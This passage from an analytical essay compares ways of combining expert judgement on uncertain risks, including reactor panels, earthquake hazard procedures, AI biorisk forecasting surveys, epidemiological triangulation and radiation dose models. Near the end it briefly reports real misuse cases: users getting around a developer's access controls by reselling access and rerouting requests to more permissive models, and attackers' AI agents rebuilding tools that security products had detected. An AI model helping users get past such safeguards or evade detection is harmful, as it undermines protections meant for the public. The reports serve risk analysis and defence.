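Theofanous answered that the calculations were the only ones available for a large pour of fuel at low pressure, that their assumptions were cautious, and that a second model had since produced similar or smaller amounts of mixing. The deeper disagreement in Theofanous (1988), *Response to "Comments on 'An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure'"*, is about when to stop analysing and decide. Theofanous wrote that a pure scientist can remain agnostic forever, but an engineer must know "when he has reached an adequate basis for a decision".

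A second review group met in 1995. Nine of its 11 experts considered the issue resolved "from a risk perspective", according to NRC's *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure*. They meant that the probability was very low, that it hardly affected a plant's total risk, and that further research was unlikely to change it appreciably. They did not claim to understand the physics fully, and they recommended more research on other interactions between molten fuel and water.

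Engineers still use a descendant of Theofanous's method. At the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Acharya, Batayneh and colleagues (2026) combine detailed physical models with faster approximations that can be run many times. Their framework for explosions beneath the reactor vessel, a different problem from the one Theofanous studied, has pointed to the hatch doors as a weak point that needs reinforcing.

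### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Equal weighting caused more trouble in earthquake research. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each consulted experts to estimate how often strong shaking would hit sites in the eastern United States. For most sites, their mean estimates differed significantly, although their medians were much closer.

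One extreme opinion can greatly change the mean of a panel's estimates without changing the median. Suppose four experts say that damaging shaking occurs once in 100,000 years and a fifth says once in 1,000 years. The median is once in 100,000 years, but the mean rate is (4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ÷ 5 = 0.00021 a year, or about once in 4,800 years. A second panel without the fifth expert would get the same median and a mean about 21 times lower, even if both panels had read the same evidence.

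The two organisations' results caused enough alarm that the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. The committee took four years, according to USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009). Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that problems in such studies usually came more from how they gathered and combined opinions than from their earth science.

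The committee's main remedy was to stop experts from advocating a theory and judging it at the same time. It distinguished three roles:

- A proponent argues for a particular model.
- An evaluator considers all the models that specialists can defend, including ones the evaluator personally dislikes.
- An integrator combines the evaluations into a distribution that represents the views of the whole informed scientific community.

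In the most elaborate version, a facilitator leads a panel whose members first act as evaluators and then advise on integration. Budnitz and colleagues wanted the experts to question each other throughout, as a team, but did not expect or require consensus. The procedure tries to record how much support each model has among the experts' colleagues. Two experts who prefer different models might still agree on this.

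The facilitator tries to create conditions in which weighting the experts equally is fair, but can use unequal weights if equal ones would misrepresent the field. The sponsors wanted to be able to reduce the weight of an outlying view that persisted after discussion. Outside reviewers are supposed to follow the process from early on, so that they can raise problems in time to correct them.

### Logic trees

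Earthquake analysts usually set out the rival models in a logic tree, a diagram whose branches are alternative models or values, each with a weight. A later question may arise only on some branches. For example, specialists may disagree about whether a fault near a power plant is still active, and those who think it is may disagree about the largest earthquake it could produce. With invented numbers, the tree has three paths:

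| Path through the tree | Weight | Chance of damaging shaking each year |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is inactive | 0.4 | 0.00005 |
| The fault is active, largest magnitude 6.5 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| The fault is active, largest magnitude 7.5 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.001 |

The weighted average is (0.4 × 0.00005) + (0.42 × 0.0002) + (0.18 × 0.001) = 0.00028, or about once in 3,500 years. The third path has the lowest weight but accounts for 63% of the total, so the result depends mainly on whether the fault is active and could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. A reader who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate the average. That is much harder with a NUREG-1150 average, because each expert's distribution already includes that expert's theory.

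A logic tree, like the model averages in the previous section, assigns no weight to possibilities it omits, such as an unmapped fault.

### Cost and criticism of the earthquake procedure

NRC guidance describes four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. Budnitz and colleagues reserve a formal panel for the fourth level. They say most technical issues don't justify a panel, and that a single integrator can handle even the hardest issues more cheaply, with some loss of confidence in the result. The full procedure takes a lot of specialists' time, and in a field with few specialists, the same people may be needed as proponents, evaluators and reviewers.

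Critics have objected to both the emphasis on procedure and the results. A National Academies review observed that the committee's central theme was how to elicit and combine opinions, and that it covered the hazard calculation itself mainly at an introductory level. Switzerland's nuclear operators commissioned one of the first studies at the highest level, and in 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued that the method had exaggerated the hazard, partly through the way it combined the experts' uncertainties.

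In 2017, Francesco Mulargia, Philip Stark and Robert Geller argued more broadly that nobody had ever validated this kind of hazard analysis by objective testing, and that several destructive earthquakes, including the 2011 earthquake in Japan, had occurred where hazard maps showed relatively low risk. If they are right, a better procedure for combining opinions would make two studies agree more often without making either more accurate.

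A similar objection applies to the aim of representing the scientific community. In the steam-explosion dispute, Berman warned that majorities of experts have often been wrong and that subjective probabilities must not become "popularity contests". Giving outliers less weight protects the average from a careless expert, but it also reduces the influence of an expert who has noticed something the others missed.

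### Forecasts of a human-caused outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has used large panels to estimate biological risk from AI. In a survey for the Institute, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They answered before Active Site announced the result of its laboratory trial with novices.

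The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning that AI had not significantly helped the novices. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given how far the AI group had fallen short of the panel's expectations.

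The Institute also asked respondents how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. This fivefold uplift raised the median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

The median answers look like those of someone who thinks that novices account for about a third of the 0.3% risk. If every outbreak had to come from a novice using AI, and nothing else changed, five times the success rate should mean five times the risk, but the panel's median rose only to 0.7%. That increase fits a risk with two parts: 0.1% that rises in proportion to novices' success and 0.2% that does not depend on it (0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%). With ten times the success rate, the same split predicts 0.2% + 10 × 0.1% = 1.2%, close to the panel's 1.3%.

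There are good reasons why the other two-thirds might not depend on novices. The question covered accidents as well as deliberate releases, so a leak from a professional laboratory would count. Trained attackers may not need the help that the trial measured. Respondents may also have thought that most novices who learned the laboratory skills would still lack the motive or materials for an attack, or would fail at a later step. They saw a stronger connection between the trial and novices' ability to complete a full virus-building procedure than between the trial and an outbreak, which supports this last explanation.

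The split is only a rough description. It treats the medians of a varied group as if they were one person's beliefs, and other assumptions would also fit the three rounded numbers. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Before the result, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%, but the median risk estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical success rate of 25%. Respondents may have been reacting to the ratio between the groups, which was five in the hypothetical case and a little over two in their own forecasts. They may also have been reacting to the hypothetical models being newer, or the explicit scenario may have made the danger easier to imagine.

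### Agreement and accuracy

On the second survey, the middle half of the answers covered a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues attribute this to respondents' having seen both the trial result and each other's forecasts. A trial result is new evidence about the world, while someone else's forecast is only indirect evidence, and people may move towards it just to avoid standing out. Because respondents saw both at once, the survey can't show how much each contributed. NUREG-1150 kept experts from discussing their numbers so that they wouldn't drift towards each other's, whereas the SSHAC procedure encourages discussion and relies on a facilitator to guard against conformity.

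The outcome in 2028 will hardly help to show which forecaster was right. If no outbreak occurs, a forecaster who said 0.005% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.995%, and one who said 1% will have given it 99%, so the result would favour the first by a factor of only 1.01. Even if the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 37% chance of a century without an outbreak.

Forecasts of the trial itself are easier to check. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although the differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues then selected the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. These 15 people's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, falling to 0.10% on the second survey.

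An analyst could use such scores to give some experts more weight, as climate scientists do with models that match past temperatures. But an expert who correctly predicted how novices would perform in the laboratory trial could still be wrong about how many people want to cause an outbreak. The most accurate group's risk estimate was also not far from everyone else's, so respondents' errors about the trial explain little of their disagreement about risk.

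### The 2025 survey

The Institute had run a similar survey before the trial. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models acquired several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

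By the time of the later survey, models had outscored most expert virologists on a test of that kind, but the new panel's median was again 0.3%. The panels were different and the earlier condition included other abilities, so the two results aren't necessarily inconsistent. Still, an analyst should be careful about using the 1.5% as a forecast of what experts would say once models reached those scores, because people may judge an ability differently once it exists and no disaster has followed.

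The 2025 survey also asked about safeguards, including having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders for suspicious requests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents thought that this and a second measure would together bring the risk back close to its original level, even if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. They must therefore have believed that attackers would still depend on something a safeguard could withhold. Their estimates of total risk alone would not have revealed this belief about the causal path to harm.

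### What the AI studies borrow from reactor practice

Like NUREG-1150, the Institute's surveys bring together people from different backgrounds, ask for probabilities instead of words like "unlikely", and keep disagreement visible. The later survey also includes a relevant experiment whose result the experts had predicted in advance, which most reactor panels lacked.

The studies differ mainly in how much of the reasoning an outsider can check. The reactor experts spent months on their analyses, and many gave a probability for each stage, so the NRC could report that they disagreed most about mixing and the top of the vessel. Parry and colleagues report forecasts for the trial, for virus-building and for the outbreak, but they don't break down the outbreak risk by pathway, so of two respondents who both answered 0.3%, one could be thinking of a laboratory leak and the other of a terrorist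 attack. SaferAI's cyber experts estimated individual steps, but using a diagram the organisers had drawn.

| Method | Who sets out the causal steps | How the answers are combined |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1150 panels | Each expert, in whatever way the expert prefers | Average with equal weights |
| SSHAC, highest level | Evaluators, who consider all defensible models | Weights meant to represent the whole field |
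| Forecasting Research Institute surveys | Each respondent, privately | Median, with quartiles |
| SaferAI's cyber model | The organisers | Random draws from one expert's ranges at a time |

None of the AI studies separates advocates from evaluators. Respondents to the Institute's surveys gave their own forecasts, so the quartiles describe the views of the 77 people it recruited. An evaluator in the SSHAC procedure would have to say how much support the information, skill and materials explanations each have among specialists. A biosecurity expert who has long argued that the need for tacit knowledge stops novices might give a low forecast in a survey but, as an evaluator, still acknowledge substantial support for the opposite view.

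The most direct attempt to apply reactor methods to AI is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. It turns probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that WASH-1400 pioneered, into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go through a list of an AI system's characteristics, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and look for hazards connected with each. They trace causal chains forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

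A systematic search of this kind reduces completeness uncertainty because assessors have to look beyond the well-known hazards. Writing down assumptions also gives reviewers specific claims to dispute, as Theofanous's bands did.

Wisakanto and colleagues think reactor methods need to be adapted for AI. An engineer can calculate how often a power system fails from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways nobody anticipated, and developers can change its behaviour with an update. These problems make it very hard to predict what an AI system will do by itself. Misuse adds a further difficulty because the disputed links in the causal path are often outside the system. For example, even a complete understanding of a model's internal workings would not show whether an attacker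 could get the necessary materials.

Because data are scarce, analysts using the workbook give broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This avoids false precision in each estimate, but errors can build up when the estimates are multiplied. Berman raised this objection to Theofanous, who had also used probability levels a factor of ten apart. If each of five steps has a true probability of 0.03 and the analyst records it as 0.01, the product is too low by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. Carrying each band's upper and lower limits through the calculation would reveal the problem, but the final range might be too wide to be useful.

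At the end, the assessors reconcile evidence from tests, models and expert opinion into a single set of risk estimates, which the workbook summarises in a report card. Decision-makers need a summary, but reconciling the evidence can hide a dispute about the causal path, such as whether skill or materials are the obstacle to a biological attack. A logic tree would show both explanations and their weights alongside the final estimates.

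## Finding evidence that separates rival explanations

The weights in a logic tree remain opinions until someone observes something that one branch predicts and another does not. By Bayes' theorem, an observation multiplies the relative weight of two explanations by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the weights, even if it was expensive to make.

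The counterfeiting trial has a ratio of 1, however many people take part, because structures A, B and C agree about its result. They disagree about things outside the trial:

| Observation | Structure A | Structure B | Structure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engraving success in the trial, without and with AI | 5% and 10% | 5% and 10% | 5% and 10% |
| Attempts a year after the AI system's release | 10 | 10 | 30 |
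| Forgers who hired an engraver | Few | Many | Few |

Suppose the police count 20 attempts in the year after the release. If attempts are independent and the average rate is steady, that count is about seven times as probable under C as under A or B. With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C rises from 0.2 to 0.64, while A falls to 0.22 and B to 0.13. The ratio of A to B doesn't change, so the count doesn't help decide whether skill or materials hold forgers back. Old arrest records might help, even if they predate the AI system, because hired engravers should appear in them often if B is right and rarely if A is.

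The count depends partly on how hard the police look for forgers. If they started looking harder after the release, they might record 20 attempts under any of the three structures.

### Smoking and the hidden cause

Epidemiologists needed evidence of this kind for smoking, since nobody could randomly assign teenagers to smoke for forty years. By the late 1950s they knew that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that some people have a trait, probably inherited, that makes them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Larger surveys could not have ruled out this explanation, because such a trait could produce the same ninefold difference.

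In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues calculated how powerful the hidden cause would have to be. Call it X, and suppose that smoking is harmless. If p₁ is the share of smokers who have X, p₀ is the share of non-smokers who have it, and X multiplies a person's risk by r, then

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

If X is harmful and more common among smokers, this ratio is smaller than p₁ ÷ p₀ and cannot exceed r. To explain a ninefold difference, X must be more than nine times as common among smokers and must raise the risk at least ninefold. For example, suppose X multiplies the risk by 20 and one non-smoker in ten has it. Even if every smoker had it, their risk would be only 20 ÷ 2.9 = 6.9 times that of non-smokers. The 60-fold difference is even harder to explain, because fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could have X. Schield, who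 has compiled material on Cornfield's work, ranks the result alongside Fisher's use of random assignment.

The argument does not rule out X, so Cornfield and colleagues also relied on the fact that nobody had suggested a plausible candidate. In 2008 geneticists found a variant associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher had imagined, but each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%.

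Other observations tested the rival explanations where their predictions differed. Lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, and a population's genes do not change that fast. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this trend was the reason scientists rejected Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. The trend is poor evidence that smoking causes cancer, since traffic also increased over those decades and doctors got better at diagnosing the disease, but it is much better evidence against a purely genetic explanation. A more rigorous test compared identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more cancer among the smokers, but it was not published until 1996, long after the dispute was over.

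Studies had also found that people's risk fell after they quit smoking. If Fisher was right, their risk should not have fallen unless the people who managed to quit had a different constitution from those who did not.

Another explanation, from the statistician Joseph Berkson, was that the studies had started with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the association between smoking and lung cancer should have weakened over the years as this initial advantage wore off, but it got stronger. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes Cornfield's group as informally working out a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence. The group could not refute every objection, and no single study settled the matter. But when pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so several moderate ones can together make a strong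 case.

### Methods with different biases

Epidemiologists now call this strategy triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining results from several approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. If such approaches agree, their shared result is probably right, because different biases are unlikely to produce the same error.

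Lawlor and colleagues set five conditions. Researchers must use at least two approaches that have unrelated biases and address the same causal question. Researchers must also allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed, and state each approach's main biases and, where possible, which way each bias pushes the result.

Comparisons are especially useful when their biases push in opposite directions. To study a suspected cause of bowel cancer, researchers might compare patients with the general population and then with people who have other cancers. Bowel cancer patients may be more likely than healthy people to recall being exposed to the suspected cause, which exaggerates the link in the first comparison. The exposure may also cause some of the other cancers, which weakens the link in the second. If the link appears in both comparisons, neither bias explains it well.

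Applying five statistical methods to the same survey is not triangulation, because an unmeasured factor can distort all five results. Studies with different designs can also share a flaw. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by acting on an enzyme, and some people inherit genetic variants that have a similar effect on it. If the enzyme also affects the heart in some other way, a statin trial and a study of those variants would both misestimate LDL's effect on the heart.

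When the results differ, the likely biases can help explain why. Estimates of how much lower blood pressure protects people from heart disease were largest in genetic studies, smaller in observational studies and smallest in drug trials. Lawlor and colleagues judged that the likely biases would exaggerate the effect in the trials and observational studies, so these biases would not explain why their estimates were smaller. Differences in duration were a better explanation. The trials followed people for about five years on average and the observational studies for about 13, whereas people with the genetic variants had lower blood pressure all their lives, about 55 years. Allowing for this made the three sets of results broadly consistent.

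### HDL cholesterol

With HDL cholesterol, the comparison undermined a mechanism that many doctors had accepted. HDL particles carry cholesterol away from the artery walls, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so raising it looked like a way to prevent them. The rival explanation was that high HDL is only a marker of good health, since people who have it tend to be leaner and more active. Both explanations predict the association, which a 2009 pooled analysis of about 300,000 people measured very precisely. They differ on whether raising HDL while changing little else would prevent heart attacks.

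Genetic variants can be used to test whether HDL cholesterol protects the heart, because people inherit them largely at random, regardless of their later habits. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL with little effect on other blood fats. If HDL protected the heart as observational studies implied, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks. They compared about 21,000 heart attack patients with 95,000 other people and found an odds ratio of 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.11, which just excludes the predicted benefit. A similar genetic analysis of LDL cholesterol found the expected harm, so the method could detect an effect.

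Drug companies had meanwhile been testing the mechanism directly:

| Drug and year of publication | Patients | HDL cholesterol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2007 | 15,067 | Up 72% | 25% more cardiovascular events |
| Dalcetrapib, 2012 | 15,871 | Up 31 to 40% | No significant effect |
| Niacin with laropiprant, 2014 | 25,673 | Up about 14% | No significant effect |
| Anacetrapib, 2017 | 30,449 | Up 104% | 9% fewer major coronary events |

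Torcetrapib alone could not settle the question because it also raised blood pressure, which might have cancelled out a real benefit. Dalcetrapib was a better test because it barely changed LDL. Anacetrapib helped patients, but it also lowered LDL and related particles by about enough to explain the improvement. A defender of the HDL mechanism could explain each drug's result separately, but would then need another explanation for the genetic results.

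The evidence is against the idea that raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks. It doesn't rule out the narrower idea that HDL particles protect arteries when they are good at removing cholesterol, because a drug could raise the amount of HDL cholesterol without making the particles work better.

### Three kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have combined evidence in a similar way to judge how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, and therefore how far to trust models that predict unusually high warming. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues drew on three kinds of evidence: processes such as how clouds and water vapour amplify warming, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates, including the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

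Each line of evidence has a weakness. The response of low clouds is hard to observe. Air pollution has offset some of the historical warming, and nobody knows exactly how much. Scientists must infer ancient temperatures from traces such as fossils and sediments.

The researchers estimated how probable each body of evidence would be for each possible value of climate sensitivity, then multiplied the probabilities. They found a 66% probability that the sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and a 90% probability that it was between 2.3 and 4.7°C. The previous IPCC report had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. All three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile with a value below 2°C. The historical record was much less useful for ruling out high values, but the amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against anything above 4.5°C.

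Multiplying the likelihoods from the three kinds of evidence is justified only if the evidence is independent for any given climate sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind favours 3°C over 5°C by three to one. Together they favour it by 27 to one if their errors are unrelated, but only by three to one if all three depend on the same judgement. There is some overlap, because scientists use climate models both to correct the historical record for the uneven pattern of warming so far and to interpret evidence about clouds. Sherwood and colleagues judged the three to be largely independent. When they tested other assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

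The result also depends on how scientists turn each kind of evidence into probabilities. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, kept the overall approach but changed the statistical method and some of the inputs, and got a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C. The two ranges barely overlap, although both come from the same three kinds of evidence.

### What AI trials can separate

Published AI uplift trials do not yet meet the conditions for triangulation. Amazon's participants wrote plans over one or two days, Scale AI's solved problems on a computer for up to 13 hours, and Active Site's worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The trials also addressed different causal questions and used different AI systems, so any of these differences could explain conflicting results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary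 approaches in advance, but the AI trials came from separate teams with separate aims.

Some measures within a trial are more informative about pathways than the final success rate. In the Active Site trial, the AI group got further at 21 of 22 steps, although no more of its members finished the core tasks, which suggests that the models helped people get started. Hong and colleagues also found that AI users made their first request for materials in the cloning task sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. If the models had supplied the missing information and people had lacked only skill, AI users should have made more correct requests. This comparison probably relies on the generous coding that Rodriguez and colleagues later criticised, so it is only weak evidence. Their reading of transcripts and notebooks is better evidence because it separates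 people who followed bad advice from people who had the right plan and still failed.

Records of individual steps are easy to misread, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. In an invented example, suppose 40 people in the internet group reach the hands-on stage and half of them succeed. In the AI group, 40 equally able people reach that stage, along with 20 weaker ones who would have dropped out without AI, and AI gives no further help. If half of the 40 and a fifth of the 20 succeed, the AI group's success rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%, compared with 50% in the internet group. AI would appear to have made people worse at laboratory work, even though it reduced nobody's chance of success. Hong and colleagues also note that participants chose when to attempt most tasks, which further complicates comparisons between tasks.

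Amazon's separate estimates for creating and revising plans can show whether a model helps people start a plan or improve one they already have. Gupta and colleagues also had one group of experts judge the science and another judge matters such as evading the police. If a model improved only the scores from the second group, as it did for some chemical plans, it probably didn't help mainly by teaching people science.

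Like the final success rates, these measures cannot settle disputes about motive or the number of attempts. The Amazon study partly accounted for defenders by having experts estimate the chance that security forces would stop each plan. But those estimates apply to security forces as they are now and do not show how police, suppliers or health agencies would react if AI made attempts more common. All the uplift trials have these gaps, so even perfect agreement among them would not be evidence about motive, attempts or defenders.

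### Reports of real misuse

AI developers can observe people who chose to use a model for their own purposes. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds such cases through detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biology cases, which Anthropic believes are the first evidence of this kind any private company has published.

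All five cases involved working scientists whose research could have beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

Unlike trials, the cases offer evidence about who wants this kind of help and what people do when a company stops them. Trained people used the models, in one case exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks, which gives some support to analysts who want to study experts as well as novices. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold access to researchers. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive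 models. A risk model that treats a refusal as the end of an attempt would therefore be wrong about at least some users.

The reports are much weaker evidence of intent. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, whether the company had uncovered a weapons programme. Koblentz answered that nobody could determine from these cases whether or how the research was connected to one. Researchers might hide their identity because they are doing secret military work, but scientists in a country where Claude is unavailable would also hide it if they only wanted the best tools. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Koblentz would look instead at the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and at other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

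Anthropic points out that people in a secret programme may not know its purpose, as was the case for many scientists in the Soviet programme. This is a good reason not to treat an innocent explanation as proof, but it also makes the suspicion harder to test, because we would expect to see innocent-looking research whether or not the suspicion is correct.

The way these cases were selected also limits what they can show. All five involved people evading regional restrictions, and Anthropic banned at least two of the researchers for that reason. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country would have had no restriction to evade, so the sample cannot show that risky research is concentrated in the countries Anthropic blocks. Careless users are also easier to detect. If safeguards caught 80% of careless users and 10% of careful ones, investigators would see eight times as many careless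 users as careful ones even if the two groups were the same size. Anthropic then chose which cases to publish, and describes them as its most notable and novel rather than typical.

In a broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is a better basis for an estimate than five chosen cases, because the search started from a group of users rather than from alarming content. But Gounder notes that the company did not say how many of the 35 had notable potential for harm.

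The same problem affects larger collections of cases. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The analysis included only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Attackers who got further may have left more detail, which would make late stages overrepresented in the sample.

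Misuse reports also lack a comparison group. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, but it can observe only what they did with AI. In one biology case, it judged that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study planning. In another, a user drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Neither report shows how long the same person would have taken with a search engine, a colleague or another company's model, or whether the research would have gone ahead anyway.

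Even a single case can reduce completeness uncertainty by showing that a pathway exists. The September report describes a Russian-linked espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and rebuilt the detected ones. SaferAI's cyber model does not include this kind of exchange between attackers and defenders. The case is a reason to consider adding one, but estimating its parameters would take other evidence, because the case does not show how often defenders still win.

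Occasionally a developer also sees what happens outside the chat. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired it. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. No uplift trial could have recorded that follow-up. But Anthropic knows about the test only because the group came back to Claude, and Anthropic also found that the group had already built simulation tools that would work without Claude.

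## Making decisions before the mechanism is settled

Epidemiologists waited decades for some of the evidence against Fisher's explanation of lung cancer. Regulators and AI companies usually have to act sooner, while several explanations remain defensible. Published work in other fields describes four ways to do this. A regulator can adopt one model as a default, require several independent barriers, check whether the dispute would change the decision, or ask experts to report separately how likely the harm is and how well they understand the mechanism.

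### A default model for low doses of radiation

High doses of ionising radiation cause cancer, and studies of atomic bomb survivors are the main evidence for how much. Nuclear workers and the public receive far lower doses. To protect them, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds some risk and that the risk is proportional to the dose:

extra risk of cancer = constant × dose

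In 2006 the US National Academies estimated that a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts would give cancer to about one person in 100, while about 42 in 100 would get it from other causes. Under the linear model, a tenth of that dose carries a tenth of the risk, or one in 1,000.

Other curves can also fit the evidence from higher doses. The illustrative curves below all predict 1,000 extra cancers if 100,000 people each receive 100 millisieverts, but their predictions differ at 10 millisieverts.

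| Curve | Assumption | Extra cancers among 100,000 people at 10 millisieverts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no threshold | Risk is proportional to dose | 100 |
| Threshold | Doses below 50 millisieverts do no harm | 0 |
| Linear-quadratic | Half the effect at 100 millisieverts depends on the square of the dose | 55 |
| Supralinear | Risk rises with the square root of the dose | About 320 |
| Hormesis | Small doses protect people | Fewer than 0 |

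About 42,000 of these people would get cancer without the radiation. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 220 cases between two unexposed groups of this size, more than twice the linear model's prediction. A study would need about 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 100 millisieverts. At 10 millisieverts it would need 3.8 million, because detecting a tenth of the effect takes a hundred times as many people. The groups would also have to match almost perfectly in smoking and other habits. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that it is much harder at low doses to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer.

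Very large studies help. In 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported on 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of radiation (for these workers, a gray is about 1,000 millisieverts). When the researchers used only doses below 100 milligrays, the estimate roughly doubled to 112% per gray, with a 90% interval of 45% to 180%. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 milligrays, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the dose-response curve at 5 or 10 milligrays. The researchers also had no direct records of who smoked.

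A regulator can use the linear model without believing it is exactly right. The model is simple and lets officials add up doses received at different times. It is also more cautious than a threshold model, although it would understate the danger if the supralinear curve were correct.

### What US regulators changed

US rules combine this model with dose limits and a principle called ALARA, which requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even below those limits. ALARA follows from the linear model because if no dose is safe, every reduction has some benefit.

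On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order said the two lacked a sound scientific basis and required plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels. The Department of Energy removed ALARA from its regulations later that year without public rulemaking.

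The NRC took longer. In the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), the nuclear engineer Katy Huff complains that public comment had been "sparse and rushed" and says the commissioners needed better data before acting. In February 2026 the NRC told a group of radiation control officials that White House review of its rules had changed how and when it consulted outsiders.

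The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The proposal would keep the linear model and the dose limits but remove ALARA. The NRC acknowledged that newer biology complicates a straight-line extrapolation, but found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It objected that, under ALARA, operators had come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible", which raised costs without a matching gain in safety. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to an extra rule on top of a speed limit.

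Under the proposal, operators would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year (1 millisievert) and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below the limit of 5 rem, operators could decline to add further protection by showing that it cost too much. The NRC's example of a reasonable cost is $5,200 for each rem of exposure avoided for one person.

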